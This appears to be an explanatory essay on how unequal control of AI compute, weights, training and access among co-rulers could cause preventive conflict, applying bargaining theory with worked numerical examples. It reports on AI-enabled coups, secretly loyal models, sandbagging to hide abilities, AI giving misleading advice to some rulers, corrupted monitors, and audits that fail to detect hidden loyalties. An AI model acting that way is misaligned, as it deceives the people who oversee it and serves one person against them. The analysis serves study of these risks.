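# Unequal control of AI and compute among co-rulers: rapid power shifts and the commitment problem

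## What would it mean for a few rulers to share control of AI?

Small groups, such as military juntas, politburos and councils of regency, have often governed countries together. Each member holds something the others need, such as the obedience of the army or the party organisation. The members are co-rulers, meaning that they jointly hold supreme power and none of them can yet dismiss the rest.

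Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may become another source of power for co-rulers to hold, and perhaps the most important one. If they govern with the help of AI that only one of them controls, that member may soon become much stronger than the others, who may see this coming while they can still act. Scholars of bargaining and war have long studied whether parties in this position can reach an agreement or have reason to fight before power shifts, though their work is mostly about states.

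### What there is to control

An AI model is a computer program that learns its abilities from data and practice, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

A training run is the process that produces a model or changes an existing one. Software repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model does well at the tasks it practises on. This process shapes the model's abilities and its loyalties, meaning whose instructions it will follow and within what limits. Developers usually describe the behaviour they want in a document called the model specification and train the model to follow it, but they cannot yet confirm that the training succeeded. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can only report that the model seems to follow the document so far. An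 AI system could therefore have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, trained into the system, to serve one person's interests.

Training an AI model produces its weights, a file of numbers that people can copy like any other file. In *AI 2027*, a near-future scenario, the weights of one fictional model take up about 2.5 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

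Compute means the chips, data centres and electrical power that AI systems need. Engineers measure the compute behind a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate the compute behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The computing power behind AI has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a report by more than 100 experts. Unlike a model's weights, a data centre can't be copied, so a co-ruler who loses one has to build another.

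Running a model, called inference, means using its finished weights for tasks such as answering a question or steering a drone. The same weights can be used to run as many copies of the model at once as the compute allows. Training and inference compete for the same chips, so whoever allocates the chips decides how much AI labour each colleague gets and how soon the next model arrives.

Access rights determine who may use a model, for what, and who can withdraw that use. They already matter politically. *Cinco nombres*, an April 2026 column in the newspaper El Heraldo, describes how Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos, which can find critical flaws in computer systems, to a small group of companies. In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of his Bloomberg column, Mukunda describes how Anthropic came into open conflict with the US Department of Defense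 by refusing to let its models power fully autonomous weapons.

Neither example involves co-rulers. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. Mukunda notes that it had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. A co-ruler who controlled the only available frontier model would have much more leverage than a supplier with competitors.

### The premise: AI in place of supporters

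States have historically relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this dependence keeps governments at least loosely responsive to people's needs, even in totalitarian states, which need human agents to staff their security apparatus. Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. AI might reduce this dependence much further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about dictators, who need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings unless AI that obeys them can perform the state's key functions.

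The premise is that if AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, rulers need fewer people willing to work for them, and the balance of power among the rulers depends more on who controls the AI.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on authoritarian government, which describes rulers as having to appease the ruling elites while repressing the citizens. AI that replaces soldiers and police would make repression easier, but each ruler would still have to appease the other co-rulers.

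It would, however, change where each ruler's power comes from. A general's power in a junta comes from the officers and troops who will follow that general. To take it away, a rival has to win those people over one at a time, and some of them will refuse or reveal the plan. Where AI systems do the soldiers' work, the rival might need only to give the systems new instructions or change who holds the administrator's credentials.

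Both parts of the condition are open to doubt. The AI would have to be capable enough. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which also starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others, says the dangers it describes require AI far more capable than today's.

The AI would also have to obey the rulers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it won't, because states guide people's behaviour by threatening punishment and an AI system has no psychology for a threat to work on. The paper therefore rejects the idea of "machine loyalty". It argues that AI makes authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they would face both autonomous systems they cannot discipline and a growing number of citizens whom those systems have put out of work.

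The point about punishment seems right, but a ruler would rely on training rather than fear to make the systems obey. The objection holds if training cannot produce reliable obedience, and nobody can yet verify whether it does. If training fails, the co-ruler who runs the data centres has less power than the others believe, though they might still act on that belief.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated control of AI does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Among co-rulers who no longer depend on mass support, the main means of correction is the other co-rulers. Anyone who predicts that one of them will come to dominate must therefore explain why the rest could not stop that ruler in time.

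No group of this kind governs any country today, and nobody has seen one succeed or break up, so the evidence has to be indirect. Bargaining theory can show what follows from given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Present trends in AI indicate how quickly a lead might open. Older regimes supply real cases in which one member of a ruling group gained power quickly, but those members still needed human followers. Scenarios combine these kinds of evidence in a concrete setting, though they are invented.

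### A committee that votes

*AI 2027* describes such a group. In this scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its models to do more and more of its AI research. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain and setting up an Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and government officials. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess.

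The stakes then rise. The President uses emergency economic powers to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI-relevant compute goes from 20% to 50%. The heads of those companies join the project in return. By now the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, the President among them, and it adopts three rules:

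- The full committee must sign off any change to the model specification.
- The AI systems must rank the committee's formal orders above the orders of any individual project leader.
- All members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's dealings with the models, so that no member can get secret help in plotting against another.

In the story, the United States still has a Congress and elections, so these people are not co-rulers in the full sense, but they do hold what the authors call the hard power.

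A vote takes effect only if somebody carries it out, so a member who runs the cluster, the linked data centres on which the models operate, could block it. After the 6–4 decision, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been communicating, and later it shuts the model down. Suppose instead that one of the four members on the losing side ran the cluster, and that the technicians and guards there were AI systems answering to that person. The majority could vote again, but it would have nobody to enforce the decision.

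The member could also pretend to comply and continue in secret, since the logs that the others read come from the same machines. The rule that ranks the committee above any individual gives some protection because it is trained into the AI systems, but someone with sole control of a training run could remove it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not work through that exact case, but they expect trouble inside the committee. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. An executive among them reasons that the President may soon order the AI systems to be loyal to him personally: "We have to act before he does." The President also sees reason to act first, since the systems grow smarter every month while an unelected chief executive controls them. Each is considering a preventive attack, meaning one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

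In the story, nobody goes through with it. Some members have scruples, and others fear that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AI would betray them. The newest model also reasons in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. As the 2028 election approaches, the committee gives both parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because any member could go to the press.

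In this scenario, the calm is temporary. The committee would eventually have to either surrender its power to democratic institutions or use AI to end democracy, possibly after purging some of its members. Those who object might also lose the vote or accept a smaller share. The decisive struggle would probably have happened in 2028, since that year's AI systems could already predict where things were heading. By 2030 every member would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if outsiders did not.

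*AI 2027* is a forecast, and it explicitly does not endorse this outcome or many of the choices that lead to it. The AI Futures Project's own recommendation came in 2026 with *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at every kind of thinking) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), that plan also involves spreading power across more companies and countries.

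The earlier scenario is a considered guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It is good evidence that informed people find such a struggle plausible, but much weaker evidence about how one would end, because the authors chose to make the members show restraint.

### Why a promise may not be enough

The executive and the President in the story might both prefer a quiet arrangement to a coup. An everyday case shows why they could still fail to agree.

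Two friends, Ana and Ben, run a café without an enforceable contract and split the profits equally. Next month the landlord will put the lease in Ana's name alone, and from then on she could change the locks and keep the business. Ana promises Ben half the profits for as long as the café exists, and she may well mean it. But Ben knows that in a month nothing will oblige her to keep her word. To protect himself, he can still insist today on closing the café and dividing the cash and furniture. Together they would end up with much less than the café would earn, but Ben might get more than he expects to get by trusting Ana.

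In a commitment problem like this one, a deal would benefit everyone but fails because someone will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them. Better information does not help, since Ana and Ben already agree on all the facts. If Ana has enough money, she could pay Ben now to be patient, and the café survives. The political scientist Robert Powell worked out a condition under which no such payment is large enough.

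In the case of co-rulers, Ana stands for the rising ruler, whose relative power is about to grow, and Ben stands for the declining ruler, whose relative power is about to fall. The lease stands for control of the AI, and closing the café stands for a purge, a coup or an attack on the data centres.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a way out, but between the United States and China. In July 2028 of the story, the two countries' AI systems, which do not trust each other at all, agree to design a third system whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty. Both countries then replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI, moving in step so that neither could gain by backing out halfway. The Oversight Committee has no enforcement mechanism as strong as this.

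Whether co-rulers could settle peacefully depends partly on the size and speed of the power shift. Its size is the change in what each ruler could secure by fighting. An AI that only writes better speeches doesn't make the ruler who controls it a threat to the others, but one that commands the drones may. If the shift takes ten years, the rulers can adjust their bargain gradually, but if it happens between two meetings, they can't adjust it until the shift is over.

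Visibility also matters, because a declining ruler cannot respond to a secret training run, but the mere suspicion of one could provoke an attack on a colleague who has done nothing. The more a fight would destroy, the more the rulers gain by avoiding it, so AI that made a takeover quick and bloodless would weaken their restraint. The last quantity is how far anyone can enforce a promise after the shift, whether through a court, an armed third party or the AI systems themselves.

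## What does each kind of control let one ruler do?

The size, speed and visibility of a power shift depend on which part of the AI one ruler controls. One person could control the compute, another the model weights, a third the training runs and a fourth the access rights, and each would have a different kind of power over the others. The times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Asset | What its holder can do that others cannot | Divisible? | Copyable? | Time to reassign or withdraw | Would the others notice? |
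|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Ration everyone's AI labour, or switch it off | Yes, chip by chip | No | Minutes to give running chips another task; months or years to build a new site | The buildings, yes; the work inside, hardly |
| Model weights | Run the model without asking anyone, given enough compute | No, part of the file is useless | Yes, in full | Hours to hand over a copy; no sure way to get every copy back | Often not |
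| Training runs | Set what the next model can do and whom it obeys | Poorly | Only by paying for the run again | Weeks or months for a large run | The run, probably; what the model learns, hardly |
| Access rights | Decide who uses the model, and for what | Yes, by person and by task | Yes, the administrator can issue more | Minutes | A cut-off, at once; a quiet downgrade, perhaps never |

Compute is the easiest of the four to share out. Three rulers can each take a data centre and post their own guards. A large site is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Its work is easier to hide, because the same chips can answer tax queries in the morning and train a new model at night, and only the site's own records show which. A ruler can therefore gain compute by changing what the chips are used for, without moving them. Forethought notes that senior figures in AI projects have a lot of influence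 over how compute is allocated, and may be able to direct more of it to their own work.

A thief can copy weights, like a secret formula, and leave the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft. Even if every co-ruler holds the same weights, one with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the model. And if one ruler keeps training the model, the others soon hold an outdated version.

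Whoever keeps the master file could also replace it. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on covert tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard crude damage to the weights as fairly easy to detect, since developers save the model at intervals during training and can compare versions. They worry more that someone will train a corrupted model separately and substitute it for the legitimate one. They propose a checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. Co-rulers could compare fingerprints to confirm that they are all running the agreed file. But the fingerprints would still match if the model in that file had been disloyal from the start.

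The training run is the hardest asset to share. Rulers can jointly decide to start a run, but it produces a single model, and the people or AI systems that choose its data and tests decide in detail what it learns. A suspicious co-ruler can't check the model line by line, as they could with ordinary software, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that corrupted training data can bias its behaviour without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system. The ruler in charge of training could also deliberately make a co-ruler's model worse, though routine performance tests would probably expose that.

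Access rights are the fastest kind of control. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if they used computation as efficiently as a human brain. A ruler who administers access could take such a staff away from a colleague and restore it the same day, which makes withdrawal useful as a threat. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that leaders who control powerful AI and deny it to their opponents could gain a large advantage in a political struggle. A ruler could also secretly give a colleague weaker answers instead of cutting off access, and the colleague may just conclude that the problem was hard.

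### Who may give the order and who can carry it out

Co-rulers could adopt rules that put all four assets under joint control, requiring a majority vote for any training run and notice before anyone withdraws access. These rules settle formal authority (who may order what), but practical control lies with whoever has the credentials, the buildings and the staff.

In AI companies, different people already hold formal authority and direct access to the models. Banerjee and Aarne describe executives who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Junior engineers lack that authority, but they work directly with the training data and the weights, and they attract less attention. An executive who wants a secret change therefore needs an engineer willing to make it, and the engineer may refuse or tell someone.

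AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could remove the need for that engineer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) documents how much research work AI companies have already handed to agents. Anthropic's models write more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase, and agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday. Senior staff still make the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as approving an expensive training run or releasing a model, but Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon start handing over some of those too. One reason is that waiting for people slows the agents down. Anthropic reports that its agents spend most of their working sessions waiting for a human to reply.

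People already check very little of AI agents' work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged records. People therefore read about one record in a million, or fewer. AI companies publish such figures voluntarily, and each counts in its own way. Automated monitoring covers far more than people could read, but the monitors are also AI systems that somebody controls.

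Rights to inspect or approve may therefore give co-rulers very little control. A ruler who commands the agents in the data centre could start a training run that the council has forbidden. The council's approval matters only if the agents refuse to start without it, which depends on their training. Formal authority has more effect while people still work in the data centre, because a technician or guard who believes that the council outranks its members can stop a run by hand.

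### Three risk factors inside a ruling group

In a report for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three things that make a coup with AI more likely: an AI workforce loyal to institutional leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. The report is mostly about a person or small group seizing a state from everyone else. Co-rulers already control the state, so the issue among them is how much of it each one actually commands.

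A co-ruler already has a recognised right to command some part of the state, so they could acquire an openly loyal AI workforce through an ordinary purchase. An interior minister, for example, could buy systems that obey the minister personally without anyone calling it a coup. If every ruler has such a workforce, the group resembles a junta in which each general has a regiment, except that an AI workforce grows with its ruler's share of the compute.

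Vague instructions could have a similar effect. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority when they conflict. Co-rulers would create the same problem if they told their systems to obey the council without saying who speaks for it when it splits. The systems would still have to follow someone's orders, most likely those of the ruler whose staff wrote the detailed instructions.

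Secret loyalties would mislead co-rulers about how many forces each of them controls. Each of four rulers might believe that a quarter of the drones will follow them, when all the drones serve one ruler. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive directs an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually these systems reach the armed forces. A co-ruler could gain control of a colleague's drones this way by tampering only with the systems that design them.

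Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that having 10% of the systems loyal would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Co-rulers might bring this about themselves by telling shared systems to stand aside when the rulers disagree. That rule looks neutral, but it would leave the decision to whoever had the loyal 10%.

Exclusive access lets one ruler alone use the AI for tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computer systems. Forethought expects access to narrow as these abilities grow more dangerous, except for leaders, who can demand unrestricted use on grounds of productivity or national security. The other members of a ruling group might vote for the restriction, because fewer users means fewer leaks and someone has to oversee the dangerous model. They could also underestimate what they were giving up, because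 a leader could instruct a secretly loyal model to hide its abilities from them by doing badly on tests.

Any one of these advantages makes the other two easier to obtain. Openly loyal systems can plant hidden loyalties in their successors. A ruler with sole use of the best research models could hide them so well that colleagues with weaker models would not find them. Secretly loyal systems can then restore exclusive access, even where everyone has the same formal rights, by fully helping the ruler they serve and giving the others poor work or misleading advice. If a co-ruler asks the shared AI whether a colleague is plotting, it might give the answer that colleague wants.

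A plotter inside a ruling group faces warier opponents than one in an ordinary company. The public may pay little attention to an AI laboratory, but the other members of a junta have their own staff and AI assistants, and a strong personal reason to check. How much checking would help them depends on how well anyone can find a loyalty that someone else has hidden.

### Can a loyalty stay hidden?

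Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), call whoever a secretly loyal model serves its "principal". In a summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they place such loyalties on two scales: how many situations trigger the loyalty, and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. A model with a narrow loyalty takes one fixed action in response to one cue. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in everything it does. A co-ruler planning to move against the others would want the broad kind.

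Nobody has publicly demonstrated a fully broad secret loyalty in a model. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a principal, but think this may soon change. They consider simple hidden triggers feasible already. The nearest case outside the laboratory came in July 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. The episode shows that a deployed model can give one person's views special weight without disclosure, but it is not evidence that anyone planned this.

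Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a narrow loyalty to one politician and tested whether black-box audits, which examine only a model's responses, could detect it. In test conversations designed to bring the loyalty out, the models showed it about 70% of the time. Auditors who used prepared prompts never found it when they didn't know whom it served, even if they knew what kind of situation would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, the success rate ranged from zero to 17%, depending on the method and the model.

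Co-rulers have an advantage here because they already have a short list of suspects. Lamerton and Roger tested one of their models by comparing the true beneficiary of its loyalty with four alternatives. When auditors also knew what triggered the loyalty, the detection rate was 18% for the true beneficiary and 4–8% for the others. In an automated audit without that knowledge, results for all five were similar. A suspicious co-ruler could guess a likely trigger, such as an open break between the rulers, but would have to stage it convincingly. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly.

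*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of hidden behaviours. Its 56 models each had one of 14 behaviours that they rarely disclosed, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With conversation alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs, and with the best additional tool, in 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%. Some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation, so these rates may overstate the chance of finding a subtle loyalty.

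Lamerton and Roger suggest that looking inside the model may succeed where their own methods failed. The *AuditBench* results give some reason for doubt, because tools for reading a model's internal activity helped with certain models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams uncovered a hidden objective. In a different exercise, investigators with only black-box access failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose. A ruler might use this kind of underperformance to hide a model's abilities from co-rulers.

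Checks on the training data did better. Lamerton and Roger had a separate AI model rate how suspicious samples of the data looked. Even where the planted examples were most diluted, one of the three samples with the top rating was planted, and finding one is enough to start an investigation. But these numbers are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might get past this check.

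All these experiments used models well below the frontier, in which researchers had planted behaviours through narrow additional training, so hidden behaviours could be harder or easier to find than the results suggest. A large laboratory might plant something subtler, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours which develop more diffusely may be harder to find than theirs. But an investigator stronger than the small model they used might find more. Nearer the frontier, Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

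A co-ruler should therefore demand the training data and the records of the training run rather than rely on questioning the finished model. But the ruler who ran the training has both and can choose what to hand over. Forethought adds that auditors may have weaker AI than the project they inspect. Monitoring a model at work offers some protection even when nobody has detected a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that monitoring can restrict the model to subtle, low-stakes actions. That protection fails if someone with access to the training process has also corrupted the monitor.

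An official auditor may not be independent. Policy Gradients, a publication on AI policy, observes that in the United States the only agencies able to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has both the means and a motive to plant them. A co-ruler whose department ran the audits would be in the same position. Kwon and colleagues still think the threat can be addressed, partly because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives investigators something specific to look for.

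### How the others could block a ruler with one asset

Each of the four assets depends on the other three. A ruler needs compute to run the weights. One who has compute but no weights can run an old or publicly available model, and could train a new one only slowly and at great expense. A training team has to stop work if the chips are shut off. Whoever operates the machines could bypass the administrator of access rights by restarting them with new credentials.

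Four rulers who hold one asset each therefore have something close to a mutual veto. Blocking is also easier than building, since the ruler with the data centres can stop a colleague's training run by cutting the power, although everyone, including that ruler, would lose AI labour they rely on. A co-ruler with a single asset can bargain and obstruct but can't easily command the others. People who predict that one ruler will quickly pull far ahead are usually assuming that this ruler already holds several assets.

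One of Forethought's scenarios makes that assumption explicitly. The US government puts frontier AI development and compute under a single authority, led by a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including the military's. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals cannot countermand the order. Someone else running the data centres could have stopped him early on, if they had noticed what he was doing.

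They would also have needed guards and technicians willing to cut the power, and in a state that runs on AI, many of those would be AI systems. The ruler who controls training could train them to be loyal to that ruler and so gain control of the data centres. The colleague who nominally owns the chips would find out only when the systems refused an order to switch the chips off.

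## Why might no division of spoils prevent a fight?

A co-ruler who expects to lose the data centres in this way has a reason to attack while still commanding the guards there. The colleague in charge of AI training could offer that co-ruler a larger share of revenue, offices and AI labour in return for not attacking. Some share ought to be large enough, because a fight would destroy part of what both want.

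Suppose two rulers are evenly matched, and a fight would destroy a fifth of everything they could share. Each then expects 40% of the total from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80%. Any peaceful split that gives each more than 40% is better for both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such splits exist under very broad conditions, so a theory of war has to explain why sensible leaders fail to agree on one.

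He finds two explanations. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how good the Japanese army had become. If they had told the Russians, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. The second explanation is the commitment problem that Ana and Ben faced, which better information does not solve.

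More openness can make an attack more likely. In Fearon's account, preventive war happens partly because both sides agree about how power is changing. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain about what he wanted. Similarly, a co-ruler who opened the training records to a worried colleague might confirm the worry.

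Powell argues that an asset's indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Two rulers can't each own half of a training run, but they could toss a fair coin for it, which would give each of them the same 50% chance as a fight without destroying anything. The coin toss fails only because the loser can reject the result and fight anyway, so the obstacle is again a promise that nobody can enforce.

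### What the rising ruler can credibly offer

Divide time into periods, and suppose that governing yields benefits worth 1 in each period, which two rulers can split however they like. A benefit that arrives one period from now is worth δ today, where δ is the discount factor. Everything there is to divide, from today onwards, is therefore worth

B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Either ruler can fight instead of bargaining. The rising ruler wins with probability p and the declining ruler with probability 1 − p. The winner takes all later benefits, but the fight permanently destroys a fraction d of them. Write M₁(t) for what the rising ruler can expect to secure by fighting in period t, and M₂(t) for what the declining ruler can:

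M₁(t) = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

M₂(t) = (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

Now suppose that p is about to rise. The rising ruler offers the declining ruler compensation, in two parts, for not fighting before then.

- **Today**, the rising ruler can give up the whole of this period's benefits, which are worth 1.
- **Later**, the rising ruler can promise anything, but the declining ruler will believe only a promise that a stronger colleague would still want to keep. From next period, the rising ruler could secure M₁(t+1) by fighting and would never settle for less. At most B − M₁(t+1) is left for the declining ruler, and since it comes a period late, it is worth only δ times as much today.

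The best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If the declining ruler can get more than that by fighting now, no offer will prevent a fight.

In this example, the rulers have a discount factor of 0.95, so B is 20. A fight destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2), and the rulers start out evenly matched (p = 0.5). None of these numbers comes from data. Fighting now gives the declining ruler 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8.

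Suppose the rising ruler's chance of winning will jump to 0.8 next period, perhaps because a new model will start controlling the drones. The rising ruler could then get 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 by fighting, which leaves at most 7.2 for the declining ruler. That 7.2 is worth 6.84 today, after discounting by one period. Adding all of today's benefits, worth 1, brings the best credible offer to 7.84. The declining ruler can get 8 by fighting now, so it attacks.

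Both rulers lose by fighting. Together they expect 16 from the fight, but they had 20 to share. An enforceable promise to split the benefits equally forever would have given each of them 10.

### Powell's condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, turns this comparison into a general condition for bargaining to break down. In the notation above, it is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

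The left side is the power shift, which is what the rising ruler will be able to secure next period, valued today, minus what that ruler can secure now. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of what the two rulers could each secure by fighting. In the example, the rulers fight because the shift, 12.16 − 8 = 4.16, is larger than the surplus, 20 − 16 = 4.

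Powell gives another way to read the same inequality. No division can satisfy both rulers if what the declining ruler can secure today plus what the rising ruler will be able to secure tomorrow exceeds the total available. Here the two claims come to 8 + 12.16 = 20.16, and the total is only 20.

For very patient rulers, whose δ is close to 1, the condition becomes much simpler. If p rises by Δ, they fight when

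Δ(1 − d) > d.

By fighting now rather than after the shift, the declining ruler gains an extra chance Δ of winning what the fight leaves intact. The cost is the fraction d that the fight destroys. Dividing both sides by 1 − d gives the smallest jump that rules out a deal:

| Share of benefits a fight destroys (d) | Jump in the chance of winning that rules out a deal |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than about 5 percentage points |
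| 10% | more than about 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |

If two rulers are evenly matched, neither one's chance of winning can rise by more than 50 percentage points, because it can't exceed 100%. In this model, they can always find a deal if a fight would destroy at least a third of the benefits, but if it would destroy only 5%, even a modest advance could make them fight.

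Less patient rulers find it easier to agree because they give more weight to today's share. At δ = 0.95, with an even match and d = 0.2, the jump has to exceed about 29 points, rather than 25, to rule out a deal. At δ = 0.90 it has to exceed 33.

### When there is room for a deal

A smaller or slower power shift changes the outcome. In every row of the table, δ = 0.95, d = 0.2 and the rulers start evenly matched, so fighting now is worth 8 to the declining ruler.

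| Rising ruler's chance of winning | Best credible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.8 in one period | 7.84 | Attack |
| From 0.5 to 0.7 in one period | 9.36 | Room for a deal |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 in three equal steps | about 9.03 | Room for a deal |
| From 0.5 to 0.95 in three equal steps | about 6.97 | Attack |

An offer above 8 makes a deal possible but does not guarantee one. In Powell's calculation, the declining ruler can keep everything except what the rising ruler could secure by fighting. In Fearon's model, however, the rising ruler sets the terms each period, and the declining ruler accepts anything no worse than fighting from the new, weaker position.

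In Powell's calculation, the declining ruler could keep at most 44% of each later period's benefits after a jump to 0.7. If the rising ruler named the terms, the declining ruler would keep only 24%. The whole package would then be worth 5.56 instead of 9.36, and the declining ruler would attack. With these numbers, a jump from 0.5 to about 0.54 is enough to cause a fight if the rising ruler names the terms afterwards. Powell's condition identifies the cases in which no bargain can work even if the rising ruler claims as little as possible.

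Fearon notes that the declining ruler has a commitment problem too. If that ruler could commit to fighting later rather than accepting harsh terms, the rising ruler would have no reason to demand such terms, and nobody would need to attack now. But both rulers know that once the shift has happened, the declining ruler will do better by giving in than by fighting.

According to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, so it may fight even if it does not expect to be attacked later. His example is the war over Kuwait, in which the United States was not at risk of an Iraqi invasion but did not want Iraq to gain so much leverage over the price of oil. Similarly, a co-ruler might attack a colleague who plans no purge, to avoid having no influence on the council for years.

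The rising ruler has the opposite interest. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising side wants to keep the peace so that its power can grow. It also notes that those models do not predict the wars that weak but rising states have sometimes started, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. A rising co-ruler is therefore likely, but not certain, to want peace.

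A rising ruler who expects to be attacked might also agree to rise more slowly. Fearon argues that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength or transfer some of them to its rival. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain too, as an example of this. Handing over part of the AI raises further problems, because the transfer changes the balance of power.

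### Slow shifts

Spreading the rise to 0.8 over three periods makes a deal possible because the rising ruler can hand over three periods of benefits before it reaches full strength. Those benefits are worth 2.85 today, and the declining ruler's later share adds 6.17, for a total of about 9.03.

The same delay is not enough when the rise is larger. If p climbs to 0.95 in three equal steps, the rising ruler can eventually secure 15.2 out of 20. That leaves the declining ruler with 4.8, which is worth only 4.12 today because it starts three periods from now. With the 2.85 from the first three periods, the declining ruler's total is about 6.97, less than the 8 from fighting.

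Yet no single step meets Powell's condition. The three steps produce power shifts of 1.88, 1.76 and 1.64, each far below the surplus of 4. If any one of them were the only change ahead, the rulers could settle. But the declining ruler has to consider all three together. The comparison that matters over n periods is

δⁿM₁(t+n) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

and here the left side is about 5.03.

Krainin (2015) shows that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist. A declining ruler who considers only whether the next loss is tolerable could accept each one and end up with almost nothing. A ruler who foresees this might attack over a change that seems minor to everyone else.

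Krainin also finds that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the single jump from 0.5 to 0.8 is due in two periods rather than one. If the rulers split today's benefits equally and fight next period, each expects 0.5 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.1. Fighting at once would give each 8. They therefore keep the peace this period, though both know they will fight in the next. A ruling group could thus look stable shortly before it breaks up.

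Smaller steps help only if the whole shift also takes longer. Suppose each period is a year, and the rise to 0.8 comes in twelve monthly steps instead of a single jump at the end of the year. The best credible offer is still worth 39.2% of all future benefits, and fighting is still worth 40%. Meeting more often would not prevent a fight, because the rising ruler still has only one year's benefits to give away before the shift is complete. If the whole rise took a week, that ruler would have only a week's benefits to give away.

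A rising ruler with enough savings could immediately make up the shortfall in its offer, provided the declining ruler could keep the payment somewhere the rising ruler could not later seize it. In the first example, the shortfall was 0.16, or about two months' benefits if a period is a year.

### When the benefits are growing

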